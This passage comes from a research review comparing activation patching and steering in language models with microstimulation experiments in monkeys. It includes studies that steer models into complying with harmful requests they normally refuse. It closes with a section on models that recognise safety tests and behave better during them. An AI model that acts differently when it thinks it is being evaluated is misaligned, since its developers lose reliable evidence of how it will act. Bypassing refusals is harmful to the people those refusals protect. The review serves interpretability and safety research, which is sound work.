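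Two studies from the following year edited the model differently. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the model represents each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", rather than black, white or empty, and that simple vector arithmetic on this representation controls its moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) replaced the repeated edits with an edit at one layer. If a single edit in the right direction is enough, the original edits may have changed the classifier's output without fully changing the information that later layers use.

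Later layers can also compensate when an experimenter removes a component's contribution, an effect called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on unrelated prompts and compared two measures of the layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the answer's logit. The total effect also includes the effect of any resulting changes in later layers.

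For most layers and prompts, removing a useful layer did less damage than expected from its direct effect. The damage should have been at least that large, because later layers lose an input too. In one example, after the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before.

They also found compensation that doesn't require a backup layer. Some MLP blocks normally subtract from the answer's logit, and they subtracted less when the attention layer was no longer adding to it. Suppose an attention layer adds 2 to the logit and a later MLP block subtracts 0.8 in response. Removing the attention layer also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 1.2. A backup layer that starts contributing 0.8 after the removal would produce the same fall. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by measuring each layer's contribution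 before and after the removal.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested individual attention heads on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect on the output that is not lost when the head is removed. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct word's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

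Self-repair appeared in several model families, but it was partial and varied widely between words. For the same head, later components sometimes compensated for very little of the loss and sometimes for more than all of it. An average repair of 60%, for example, would not mean that the model restores 60% of the signal each time.

Part of the repair, possibly 30%, came from the model's final rescaling of the residual stream. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda describe the change in the logit as

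Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the removal, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If the original logit is 10, S/S′ is 1.02 and the head's contribution falls by 0.5, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than a third of the loss, although no later component has responded to it.

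When an injected signal conflicts with the model's own, a patch can weaken the natural signal at one site while rescaling strengthens the surviving copies. If the answer then stays the same, the model may seem to have resisted the injected signal, but the cause could be rescaling, which does not depend on what either signal means.

#### Correction without an intervention

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some of this compensation is part of normal processing. The study compared what successive layers add to the residual stream while models read ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to write a vector that partly opposed the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' vectors was about −0.2. If two such vectors have the same length, the later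 one cancels about 20% of the earlier one.

The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger as training continued. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often wrote a vector in the same direction, partly replacing it. The next layer's response changed almost linearly between these extremes, which is good evidence that it responds to the contribution itself, rather than both layers merely depending on a common cause.

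The next layer corrects changes only in some directions. For a small change Δ in certain directions, it adds about λΔ, which leaves (1 + λ)Δ in the residual stream. Among the main directions in a layer's contribution, Patrawala and colleagues found many values of λ near −1 and a smaller group near 0.5. An injection at the patched site therefore disappears after one layer if its direction has λ = −1, but grows by half if λ = 0.5.

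The researchers suggest that this correction may explain why steering often needs such large vectors. In their tests, the next layer's ability to oppose a contribution began to weaken once they had more than doubled the contribution. They did not test this explanation on steering itself. A test could compare the steering strength needed in these five families with that needed in GPT-2 and Phi, the two families without the pattern. If correction is the main obstacle, steering in GPT-2 and Phi should work with vectors closer to the size of the model's own signals.

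The pattern does not appear in GPT-2, which also limits what the pattern can explain. The Othello model is similar in design to GPT-2, so its restored disc may have come from attention to earlier moves instead. Shinkle and Heimersheim studied stable regions in GPT-2 Large, so those regions do not seem to require this kind of correction.

### A patch that points to several answers

Most patching experiments have one natural answer and one injected answer, so they cannot show which part of the injected activation had the effect. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studies how a model finds an item in a list. Its pairs of prompts can show which part had the effect because each way of finding the item gives a different answer.

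The model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The researchers then replace the residual stream at the last token with the one from another prompt. In that prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They do this just before the layers that retrieve the answer, so the injected activation carries the information needed for the lookup, but the model looks up the answer in the original list.

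| What the injected activation carries | Answer in the original list |
|---|---|
| The position of the right pair, here second (positional) | Jam |
| The name in the question, Ann (lexical) | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer itself, pie (reflexive) | Pie |
| No effective signal | Tea |

The model needs the reflexive mechanism for some questions, even though it seems redundant. A transformer processes text from left to right, so in "Tim loves tea" the activation at "Tim" cannot contain anything about tea. To answer a question about who loves tea, the model first has to identify the right name and then find it in the list.

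The pointer also has to match something in the surviving text. When the researchers changed the other prompt so that Ann loved cod, which was not in the original list, the patched model did not answer "cod". When they made the same patch one layer later, it answered "cod", because by then the activation held the answer itself and no longer depended on the list. Moving a patch by one layer can change what it injects.

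#### How the mechanisms combine

With 20 groups of items in the list, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many others came from nearby groups. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms mattered more in the middle. The lexical mechanism was more important than the reflexive one when the question asked for the last item in a group, and less important when it asked for the first.

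Gur-Arieh and colleagues reproduced this with a formula that adds the three contributions to the logit of each group i:

Yᵢ = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex (if i = i_L) + w_ref (if i = i_R)

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the three mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ is larger in the middle of the list. The weights w_lex and w_ref also vary with position. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms each raise the logit of one group, while the positional mechanism raises the logits of i_P and the groups near it.

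Suppose the positional mechanism points to group 6 and adds 4 to its logit, with a width of 2 groups, while the lexical mechanism adds 4.5 to group 14. Group 14 is the most likely answer, at 35%, compared with 21% for group 6. But groups 4 to 8 together have 57%, so the positional mechanism has more influence overall. Group 10, halfway between the two, has less than 1%. If the positional bell curve were half as wide but had the same area, its peak would be twice as high, and group 6 would have 89% and group 14 would have 3%. The width of a signal can therefore change which answer is most likely, even if its total weight stays the same.

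This is useful to compare with the monkeys' ring. Seven groups lie between 6 and 14, so an intermediate answer exists, but the model does not average the positions. The measured logits similarly had separate peaks at the positions the mechanisms pointed to.

The researchers compared the formula's predictions with the model's answers on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B on one of the tasks.

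| Version of the formula | Question about the first item | Question about the last item |
|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| All groups equally likely | 0.44 | 0.49 |

Earlier work suggested that models retrieve such items purely by position. That account, shown in the fifth row, does slightly worse than treating all the groups as equally likely.

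The formula also leaves out interactions between the mechanisms. The lexical mechanism contributed more when it pointed near where the positional one did, and less when it pointed near where the reflexive one did. Since the formula fits so well without these interactions, addition seems to capture most of the average behaviour.

But the researchers averaged the probabilities from 150 patches for each combination of positions. As in the landmark example, the three mechanisms could combine on every prompt, or different prompts could follow different mechanisms, and the same formula could fit the averages in both cases. Comparing the formula's predictions with the probabilities from each patch would help to distinguish them.

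The relative strength of two injected signals also depends on the remaining text, so it is not a fixed property of the activation that carries them. When the researchers inserted filler sentences between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became slightly more influential. But with about 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

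### Tracing a steering vector through the model

Patching can also show how a steering vector's effect travels through a model. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) studies vectors that make a model refuse a request or stop it from refusing. When a vector steers the model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse, the injected signal directly conflicts with the prompt.

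They ran three models on the same text with and without steering, and used the difference to estimate the importance of each connection between components. They then kept the steered activity in the most important connections and restored the unsteered activity everywhere else. About 10% of the connections recovered 85% of the steering effect on the logits, while random sets twice as large recovered less than 10%.

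Vectors from different training methods acted through largely the same connections, even though their cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42. Two injected signals can therefore point in quite different directions where they enter and still affect the output through largely the same route.

The most informative test separated the two parts of attention. Attention scores determine which earlier positions the model reads from, and value vectors determine what information it takes from them. Cheng and colleagues froze either the scores or the value vectors as they were without steering, while the rest of the model received the steering vector. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests.

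| Model | Steered normally | Attention scores frozen | Value vectors frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 80% | 74% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85% | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 83% | 70% | 33% |

On average across these tests and similar ones that induced refusal on harmless requests, freezing the attention scores reduced the effect of steering by 8.83%, freezing the value vectors reduced it by 64%, and removing the steering vector's direct input to the MLP blocks reduced it by 45%. These figures add up to more than 100% because the components feed into one another.

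During steering, the model reads from much the same positions as before, but the information it takes from them now includes the injected signal. Steering therefore mostly does not work by turning the model's attention away from the request. This fits Yang Ou's haiku experiment, where the model wrote about the injected topic even though its attention to the requested topic had increased.

It also supports the idea that the signals add, at least within attention. If the attention scores stay the same, an attention layer outputs a rescaled version of its natural output plus a term that depends on the steering vector. The MLP blocks combine signals in a more complicated way, which the study did not examine in detail.

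The small role of attention scores may partly reflect how the researchers steered. They added the vector at every position in both the prompt and the answer, so attention did not have to carry it between positions. A patch at a single position leaves copies of the original signal everywhere else, and its effect may depend much more on whether later positions read from it. Repeating the experiment with a vector added at only one position would test this. The researchers also studied only refusal, and they chose the important connections using cases where steering had succeeded, so their results provide little evidence about why steering fails.

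### Effects that a patch creates

Self-repair can make a site look less important than it is, but patching can also overstate a site's importance, especially when researchers overwrite only one direction within an activation and leave the rest in place. They often find this direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the direction so that patching it changes the output in the intended way.

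In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that such a patch can work by activating a dormant pathway, one that could affect the output but normally carries no signal. They illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second is the dormant pathway, because it would affect the output but is always zero.

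Suppose the input is 1 and the patch comes from a run with an input of 5.

| Direction patched | Hidden units after the patch | Output | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 | +4 |
| First unit plus second | 3, 2, 1 | 5 | +4 |
| First unit minus second | 3, −2, 1 | −3 | −4 |
| All units | 5, 0, 5 | 5 | +4 |

Patching the sum of the first two units works as well as patching the third, although those units never carry the network's input to its output. The first unit differs between the two runs, and the patch spreads part of that difference to the second unit, which changes the output. Patching everything cancels this change because the third row has the opposite effect.

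Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Each of their sentences mentioned two people, such as Mary and John, and said that John gave something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They patched information about the order of the names, which should make the model answer "John". The table shows how much the correct name's lead over the other name fell, where 100% means the names tied and 200% means the other name led by as much as the correct name had.

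| What they patched | Fall in the correct name's lead | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| A whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| One trained direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that cannot affect the output on its own, like the first unit in the tiny network. Removing this part eliminated most of the patch's effect in the MLP layer but little of it in the residual stream. The researchers conclude that the direction in the residual stream carries information the model uses, while the patch in the MLP layer mostly creates an effect.

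In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed DAS, object to calling this an illusion. They see such effects as facts about how a network distributes information across its units. They also argue that the test rejects good explanations. By their calculation, even the third unit in the tiny network keeps only 20% of its effect once they remove its disconnected part, and the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

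Wu and colleagues got that figure because removing the disconnected part shortened the vector and they did not restore its length to 1, which patching along a direction normally requires. With the length restored, the output is 5 again. But the same is true for the sum of the first two units, because only one direction in this network affects the output, and removing the disconnected part turns both candidates into that direction. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test cannot identify the genuine pathway here, though for a different reason. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where hundreds of directions in the MLP layer can affect the output.

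They also regard a switching rate of 4.2% as a failure to find anything relevant. They criticise the use of logits because a patch that lowers the probability of the correct name from 50.5% to 50.25% cuts its lead by about half without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that several components often share a task, so one that consistently removes half of the lead is important even if it cannot switch the answer alone.

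This patch seems to have had a partial effect on many prompts. If it had completely reversed the lead on some prompts and done nothing on the rest, about 23% of the answers would have had to switch to produce the mean fall of 46.7%. An effect spread across many prompts is harder to dismiss, but it does not show that the model normally uses the pathway.

A second experiment, on factual recall, trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues also object that such a direction may only produce one particular answer. This seems right, and it makes the factual experiment weaker evidence than the one with names.

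#### When a part does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz put the dispute in more general terms. For small changes, the effect of patching a direction d of length 1 is approximately

e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ)

where Δ is the difference between the two activations and w measures how the output responds to changes in each direction. If researchers divide an activation into perpendicular directions, the effects of patching each one add up to the effect of patching the whole. In the tiny network, this gives 4 + 4 − 4 = 4. One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining parts would move the output back. In GPT-2, the whole MLP layer scored −8% and the trained direction 46.7%, so the rest of the layer would have to contribute roughly −55%.

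Training can favour such directions. DAS usually trains a direction so that patching it makes the intended answer more likely, with no penalty for having a larger effect than patching the whole activation. In the movie review task, patching a trained direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as switching the entire review. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of switching the input, most of the excess disappeared. They found this across fourteen models, which is strong evidence that much of the excess comes from the training objective.

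Inside the networks, DAS often had an effect even where patching the whole activation had no significant effect. Most of this extra effect depended on changes in attention scores, which had little influence on refusal steering. A trained patch and a steering vector may therefore affect the same answer in different ways.

These results support Makelov and colleagues' view of what a patch reveals about normal processing, but they also support the reply's point that the effect follows from ordinary geometry, without a special hidden mechanism. A simple control is to patch the whole activation at the same site. If patching a single direction moves the answer further than patching the whole activation, the extra movement comes from leaving out parts of the injected activation that would have moved the answer back.

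## Whether an artificial signal behaves like a natural one

Conflict experiments use the injected signal as a substitute for one the brain or model could have produced itself. If current in MT acts like upward motion, a monkey that looks halfway between up and right shows how its brain combines two directions. If the current instead creates a pattern of activity that no visible motion could, the same eye movement may only show how the brain responds to an unusual disturbance.

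### What the current activates

Imaging in cats and mice suggests that even weak currents activate a sparse scatter of neurons, some of them millimetres from the electrode, rather than a small ball of neurons around its tip. Newsome and colleagues gave the radius of such a ball as 85 micrometres for a current of 10 microamps. The current probably acts on axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, within a few tens of micrometres of the tip, and these axons can belong to cell bodies much further away.

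This could be a problem in MT, where nearby sites can have opposite preferred directions. But where Newsome and colleagues found an effect, the current almost always shifted the monkey's choices towards the preferred direction of the stimulated site, so most of the added activity that influenced those choices must have favoured that direction.

The scatter could still weaken the signal. Suppose 70% of the activated neurons prefer upward motion and the other 30% have preferences spread evenly over all directions. In a vector sum, the scattered neurons cancel each other out, so the injected signal still points up. A vector average also divides by the number of activated neurons, including the scattered ones, which makes the injected signal 30% shorter than if every activated neuron preferred upward motion.

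### Inside and outside the natural range

*Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code* (Jazayeri and Afraz, 2017) describes neural activity as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron's firing rate. The patterns that occur during a task fill only a small part of this space, and the paper calls that part the intrinsic manifold. For example, if two neurons always fire at the same rate, their natural activity lies on a diagonal line. Raising both rates equally keeps the activity on the line, while raising only one moves it off.

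What an experimenter can conclude depends on which kind of change the stimulation makes.

| Injected activity | Behaviour changes in a specific way | Behaviour does not change |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the natural range | These neurons carry a signal that drives the behaviour | The behaviour may not depend on these neurons, or may also need others to change |
| Outside the natural range | The same, and the unnatural part of the activity probably did not matter | Very little, because the stimulation may have missed the relevant pattern |

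Jazayeri and Afraz describe a misleading null result in mice. Silencing the premotor cortex on one side of the brain did not disrupt the preparation of movements, apparently because the other side compensated, but silencing both sides did.

They regard MT as a favourable place for crude stimulation. Neurons in one column mostly become more or less active together, so a current that excites the whole column produces activity close to the natural range.

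But activity that is natural for one column can be unnatural for the brain as a whole. Conflict experiments always create this mismatch, because they activate MT neurons tuned to upward motion while the eyes and V1 signal rightward motion. Even if the stimulation perfectly imitated MT's response to upward motion, a single patch of dots moving right could not produce the same overall brain state.

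Unnatural activity can also cause unnatural experiences. Jazayeri and Afraz mention an experiment in which people saw some colours they had never seen when single light-sensitive cells in their eyes were stimulated. The experiment would have missed this if people could only answer with ordinary colour names. Similarly, if current in MT made the dots look strange, a task that only lets subjects choose a direction on a ring would not reveal it.

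### A large push with no effect on the arm

O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022), in *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, tested whether moving activity further from its normal state has a larger effect on behaviour. They made neurons in the motor and premotor cortex of two monkeys sensitive to light, then activated them with light for 200 milliseconds at various points before and during reaches. The light moved activity further than the largest distance between any two states in normal reaches, but did not change the arm's path. Its main effect on behaviour was that it made the monkey slightly slower to start reaching when it hit premotor cortex just as the monkey got the signal to move.

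The light shifted the activity for every reach direction by the same amount, so the differences between directions did not change. The shift also faded quickly once the light went off.

In two other monkeys, electric current shifted the neural activity and sometimes also drew the states for different reaches towards a common point. Across 12 sessions in the primary motor cortex, one of which used light, the monkey's hand movement changed more when the states moved closer together (R² = 0.63). The size of the overall shift did not predict the change in movement.

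O'Shea and colleagues use a simulated network to explain the weak effect of a large shift. Only K of the network's N dimensions control the task, and a random push of length 1 typically has a length of √(K/N) within those dimensions. K is 1% of N, so the part of a random push that affects the task is typically only a tenth as long as the whole push. This may partly explain why current through randomly chosen electrodes had so little effect on behaviour in Soldado-Magraner and colleagues' dlPFC experiment.

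The effect of the current raises a harder problem. Apart from the overall shift, drawing a state x towards a common point c changes it to

x′ = kx + (1 − k)c

where k is the fraction of the original distance that remains. This is a weighted average of the natural state and a fixed one, and it happens at the stimulated site, before any readout. O'Shea and colleagues report the change as a ratio of variances, which corresponds to k². A ratio of 0.64 would mean that k is 0.8 and the common point has a weight of 20%.

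If current did the same in MT, it could cause the kind of impairment that would make summation look like averaging in Groh and colleagues' experiments. The evidence comes from motor cortex, so this is only a possibility. Researchers could test it by recording near the electrode in MT and checking whether the activity patterns for different dot directions become more alike during stimulation.

### What stimulation does to confidence

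If current in MT felt nothing like motion, a monkey might become less sure of its answer whenever the current was on. *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision* (Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues, 2014) tested this at 63 sites in MT and a neighbouring motion area, MST. Two monkeys judged whether dots moved in one direction or its opposite. On half the trials, a third target appeared after the dots had gone, and choosing it earned a smaller but guaranteed reward. Monkeys choose this safe option more often when the motion is weak, so how often they choose it indicates how confident they are.

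The current made the monkeys choose the safe option less often when the dots moved in the stimulated neurons' preferred direction and more often when the dots moved the other way, but it did not increase safe choices overall. It shifted safe choices more at sites where it shifted direction choices more, with a correlation of 0.87.

According to the model Fetsch and colleagues fitted, the current had about the same effect as making another 11% of the dots move in the preferred direction. If 11% of the dots moved the other way, the two signals would roughly cancel, and the monkey should be as unsure as it is with random motion. The researchers estimated the current's effect from the safe choices alone, and the model then predicted the direction choices well.

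They also ran 42 sessions in which they replaced the current with extra moving dots. The results were similar, except that the current made the monkeys about 17% less sensitive to motion and the extra dots did not. In the model, this loss of sensitivity comes from noise, since the current raised the variance of the evidence by about 24%, compared with 4% for the extra dots.

At eight sites, Fetsch and colleagues raised the current to 75 microamps, which probably activated columns with many different preferred directions. The monkeys became less accurate and chose the safe option on 49% of trials instead of 45%. They could therefore use the safe option to report lower confidence, which makes the result with weak currents more convincing.

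This is strong evidence that weak current in these areas acts like motion in a two-choice task, but weaker evidence about the ring experiments. With two opposite directions, the brain needs only the balance of evidence between them, so other unnatural features of the activity might not affect the choice or the confidence. The extra noise could also matter more on a ring, where averaging two nearly opposite signals can look like competition between them if their strengths vary.

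### Conflicts between two real signals

Averaging also happens with natural signals, which is the best reply to the worry about artificial ones. Lisberger and Ferrera's monkeys averaged the motion of two real spots, with no current to distort the activity. The monkeys had trouble following just one spot until they had trained for a long time on a cue that identified it. Conflicts between natural signals can therefore also lead to either averaging or following one signal.

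Two spots are an imperfect match for dots plus current because the spots appear in different places, while experimenters usually put the dots in the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons respond to. The displays that Zohary and colleagues showed to people are a closer match, because dots moving in several directions shared a single display. People adjusted the display until the overall motion seemed to point straight up.

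When the directions had similar strengths, people's settings followed the mean direction. As one direction became more prominent, most people's settings moved from the mean towards that direction. If 40% of the dots move at 0° and 20% each at 30°, 60° and 90°, the vector average points to about 35° and the most common direction is 0°. Either competition or normalisation could produce a move towards 0°. For example, if normalisation makes each direction's weight proportional to the square of its share of the dots, the average points to about 24°.

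Some people could match either the mean direction or the most common one, depending on their instructions, so the task can change the outcome even when no electrical current is applied.

Natural and injected signals may still differ in how easily the brain can ignore them. A trained monkey can use a real spot's position and colour to select or disregard it, but an injected signal may have no such identifying features. Fetsch and colleagues' monkeys did not correct for the current, even though doing so would have earned them more rewards. However, nothing on the screen marked the trials with current.

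A direct test would first train a monkey to use a cue to choose between two real motions, then replace one of them with electrical current. If the monkey could still follow the cued motion, the current would be acting much like a second moving object. If the monkey went back to averaging, then it could be averaging during stimulation partly because the current gives it nothing to select.

### Matching the current to an image

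The meaning of an electrical current is harder to determine in the inferior temporal cortex, an area that responds to complex objects, because there is no simple scale like direction. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) used an artificial vision network to predict how current there would change what monkeys reported seeing. The network's units lie on a flat sheet, with similar units close together, as in cortex. The researchers matched positions on this sheet to electrodes in two monkeys by comparing responses to 4,000 images. They did not train the network on the monkeys' choices.

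They simulated the current as extra activity that fades with distance d from the electrode:

Δr(d) = A e^(−d/λ)

Here A grows with the pulse frequency up to a limit of 200 spikes per second, and λ grows with the current.

For each site, the researchers generated seven images, ranging from one that should strongly reduce the site's activity to one that should strongly increase it, while holding the predicted activity at other sites constant. The monkey saw one of the seven and then chose which of the two extreme images it resembled more. Electrical current at the site should push the choice towards the image that increases activity, so it conflicts with an image from the other end of the range.

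In the first experiment, sites with larger predicted effects tended to have larger actual effects (r = 0.53), but the average shift was not significantly different from zero. In the second, which used nine sites in one monkey, the average shift was significant (p = 0.043), but the predictions no longer matched the differences between sites. Mehrer and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the declining quality of the electrode signals. The simulated current may also be too simple, since it excites all nearby units smoothly, while imaging suggests that real current excites a sparse scatter of neurons.

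The predictions are therefore promising but far from reliable. The image sequences may be more useful for conflict experiments because they give each injected signal a natural counterpart that the monkey can also see.

Mehrer and colleagues also describe earlier work in which researchers generated images that monkeys confused with having this area stimulated by light. This is about as direct a test of naturalness as an animal can provide. They also mention a patient who saw faces superimposed on whatever he was looking at while a face-selective area was stimulated. He was apparently aware of both the natural and injected signals without their merging into one object.

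### How far steering moves a language model

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that almost surely no prompt would produce exactly the same activation in a language model as steering does. Their proof covers random vectors and the usual kind of steering vector, the difference between two average activations. Even if an experimenter designs a vector to match another prompt's activation at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next.

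The proof relies on the fact that prompts can be listed one by one, while activations can vary continuously. Fractions can also be listed, and a randomly chosen point on a number line is almost surely not a fraction, even though there are fractions as close to it as you like. So the proof rules out an exact match but doesn't show how close the nearest natural activation is, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work.

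Their experiments offer some evidence about how far steered activations are from natural ones. In three small models, they used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token at each position. It worked on ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones, which were far from the activations of any token it tried. The prompt with the closest activations was usually the original prompt. In one case, steering made a model recommend sabotaging colleagues in reply to a question about career advice. The closest prompt was that same question, to which the unsteered model gave ordinary advice.

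This fits the steering formula, in which the original activation remains in the sum. But the search considered only prompts of the same length, so a longer prompt might have come closer.

Mishra and colleagues also added up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour to the prompt. With enough examples, the unsteered model behaved similarly to the steered one, but its activations moved further from the steered model's. They conclude that examples and steering work by different mechanisms, contrary to the idea that the two are equivalent.

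Overall distance between activations is a poor test of whether steering acts like examples do, because the examples also change many things unrelated to the behaviour. Suppose steering moves an activation by 5 in one direction, and the examples move it by the same 5 and by another 8 in directions that reflect only their wording. The steered activation is then closer to the original activation (5 away) than to the one with examples (8 away), although steering and the examples moved it equally in the relevant direction.

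#### What later layers do with unnatural activations

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied how later layers treat natural and artificial activations. They rotated each activation through a full circle without changing its length, passed every point on the circle through one or more layers, and measured how much the layers lengthened or shortened it.

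Natural activations usually grew moderately, while artificial ones with the same mean and covariance shrank at many layers. At the best layers in three models, a threshold on growth separated the two kinds with scores of 0.965 to 0.997, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

As artificial activations passed through more layers, their growth became more like that of natural ones. Finlayson and colleagues take this as evidence that the model pulls artificial activations towards natural regions. They suggest that steering works by moving an activation from one region to another. When they adjusted the steering strength to place each activation in the region for Chinese, the model produced 4% more Chinese tokens and 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens than with a fixed strength.

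Because of this correction, it is less of a concern that an injected activation starts out unnatural. However, like the stable regions described earlier, the correction could make a mixture of two signals look like a winner-take-all outcome.

The results also show a weakness in a common kind of distance test. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) calls an activation out of distribution if it is further from the natural average than 95% of natural activations, after adjusting for how much natural activations vary in each direction. Finlayson and colleagues' artificial activations would mostly pass such a test because they have the same average and variation as natural ones.

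### Distance and mechanism

An activation can also leave the natural range without harm. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an intervention can move an activation outside that range. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the horizontal coordinate of one natural activation, (1, 0), with the vertical coordinate of another, (0, 1), gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They also found that three common methods, including patching with the difference between two averages, move activations in real models away from the natural distribution.

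If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 doesn't change the result, because W(h + v) = Wh. The activation h + v is unnatural, but everything that depends on the result stays natural. The change is misleading when it activates a dormant pathway.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance can distinguish these cases. They gave four language models hidden pathways that stayed inactive on all the ordinary test prompts. They then made about 1.4 million interventions, including patching and steering, and switched the pathways off to see which successes depended on them.

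Two standard distance measures did worse than chance on a task of choosing "he" or "she", scoring 0.21 to 0.46 on the same scale. Successful interventions that relied on a hidden pathway were often closer to natural activations than those that did not. On a second task, matching verbs to their subjects, the scores never exceeded 0.62.

Liu and Chen had more success with a test of later layers. They restricted each later neuron to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the answer's lead disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the scores in the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70.

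They then applied the test to the original models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one method on the verb task, after the researchers prevented it from using the main natural signal. Ordinary interventions may therefore be safer than the planted pathways suggest, although the test can miss unusual combinations.

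A steered activation's distance from natural ones is weak evidence about whether it behaves like them. Researchers also need to know whether later layers process it as they would a natural signal.

### Controls for steering

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares real steering vectors with three kinds of control:

- Random vectors of the same length test whether any push of that size would work.
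- Vectors made from the same examples with shuffled labels test whether the effect comes from the examples or the procedure instead of the concept.
- Vectors chosen to disrupt unrelated prompts equally test whether general disruption explains the effect.

On the paper's measure of change in the intended direction, the real vectors averaged 0.124 and all three controls were close to zero. This is good evidence that the effect depends on the vector's direction. The paper notes that this does not mean the direction is the model's only representation of the behaviour.

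*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) also uses random vectors, matched in size at each token position. A random vector is a weak control because it mostly misses the directions that affect the behaviour, as a random push does in O'Shea and colleagues' network. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 10 typically has a component of only about 0.16 along any given direction. A real vector for an unrelated concept is a stronger control because the model already uses it. Yang Ou's haiku experiment included such a control.

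Replacing only part of an intervention with something random gives less consistent results. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane defined by two directions. Replacing one direction with a random one worsened control of most models, but Qwen2.5-7B remained easy to steer. The remaining direction, which represented refusal, was apparently enough to steer that model.

Researchers can also compare steering that agrees with the prompt to steering that conflicts with it. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steered descriptions of the sea between calm and storm, using vectors from 5% to 50% of the average length of the layer's activations. Steering a calm passage towards a storm was easier than the reverse. Researchers who tested only one direction could mistake their result for a general rule about whether steering or the prompt has more influence.

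None of these controls tests whether a natural conflict would have the same outcome. A prompt that contains both signals would be the equivalent of Lisberger and Ferrera's two spots. For example, researchers could tell a model that one friend wants a haiku about the sea and another wants one about quarks, without indicating whose request matters more. They could then compare its haikus with those it writes when the prompt mentions only the sea and they inject the signal for quarks.

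The two versions would need signals of similar strength. To match them, researchers could measure how often the model writes about quarks after a written request with the chosen emphasis, then find the steering strength that produces the same rate after a neutral prompt. If the prompt with both requests then led to haikus about both topics, while steering led to haikus about quarks alone, the one-sided outcome would reflect how the second signal entered the model. If the results matched, researchers could compare the later layers in the two versions to see whether the model had also reached its answers in the same way.

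## Steering models that recognise a safety test

Before releasing a language model, developers test it in invented scenarios to see whether it will do anything dangerous. A model that recognises a scenario as a test may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", and some try to remove it by steering. They suppress the model's representation of being in a test, or inject the opposite one, and treat the resulting behaviour as evidence of how the model would act in real use.

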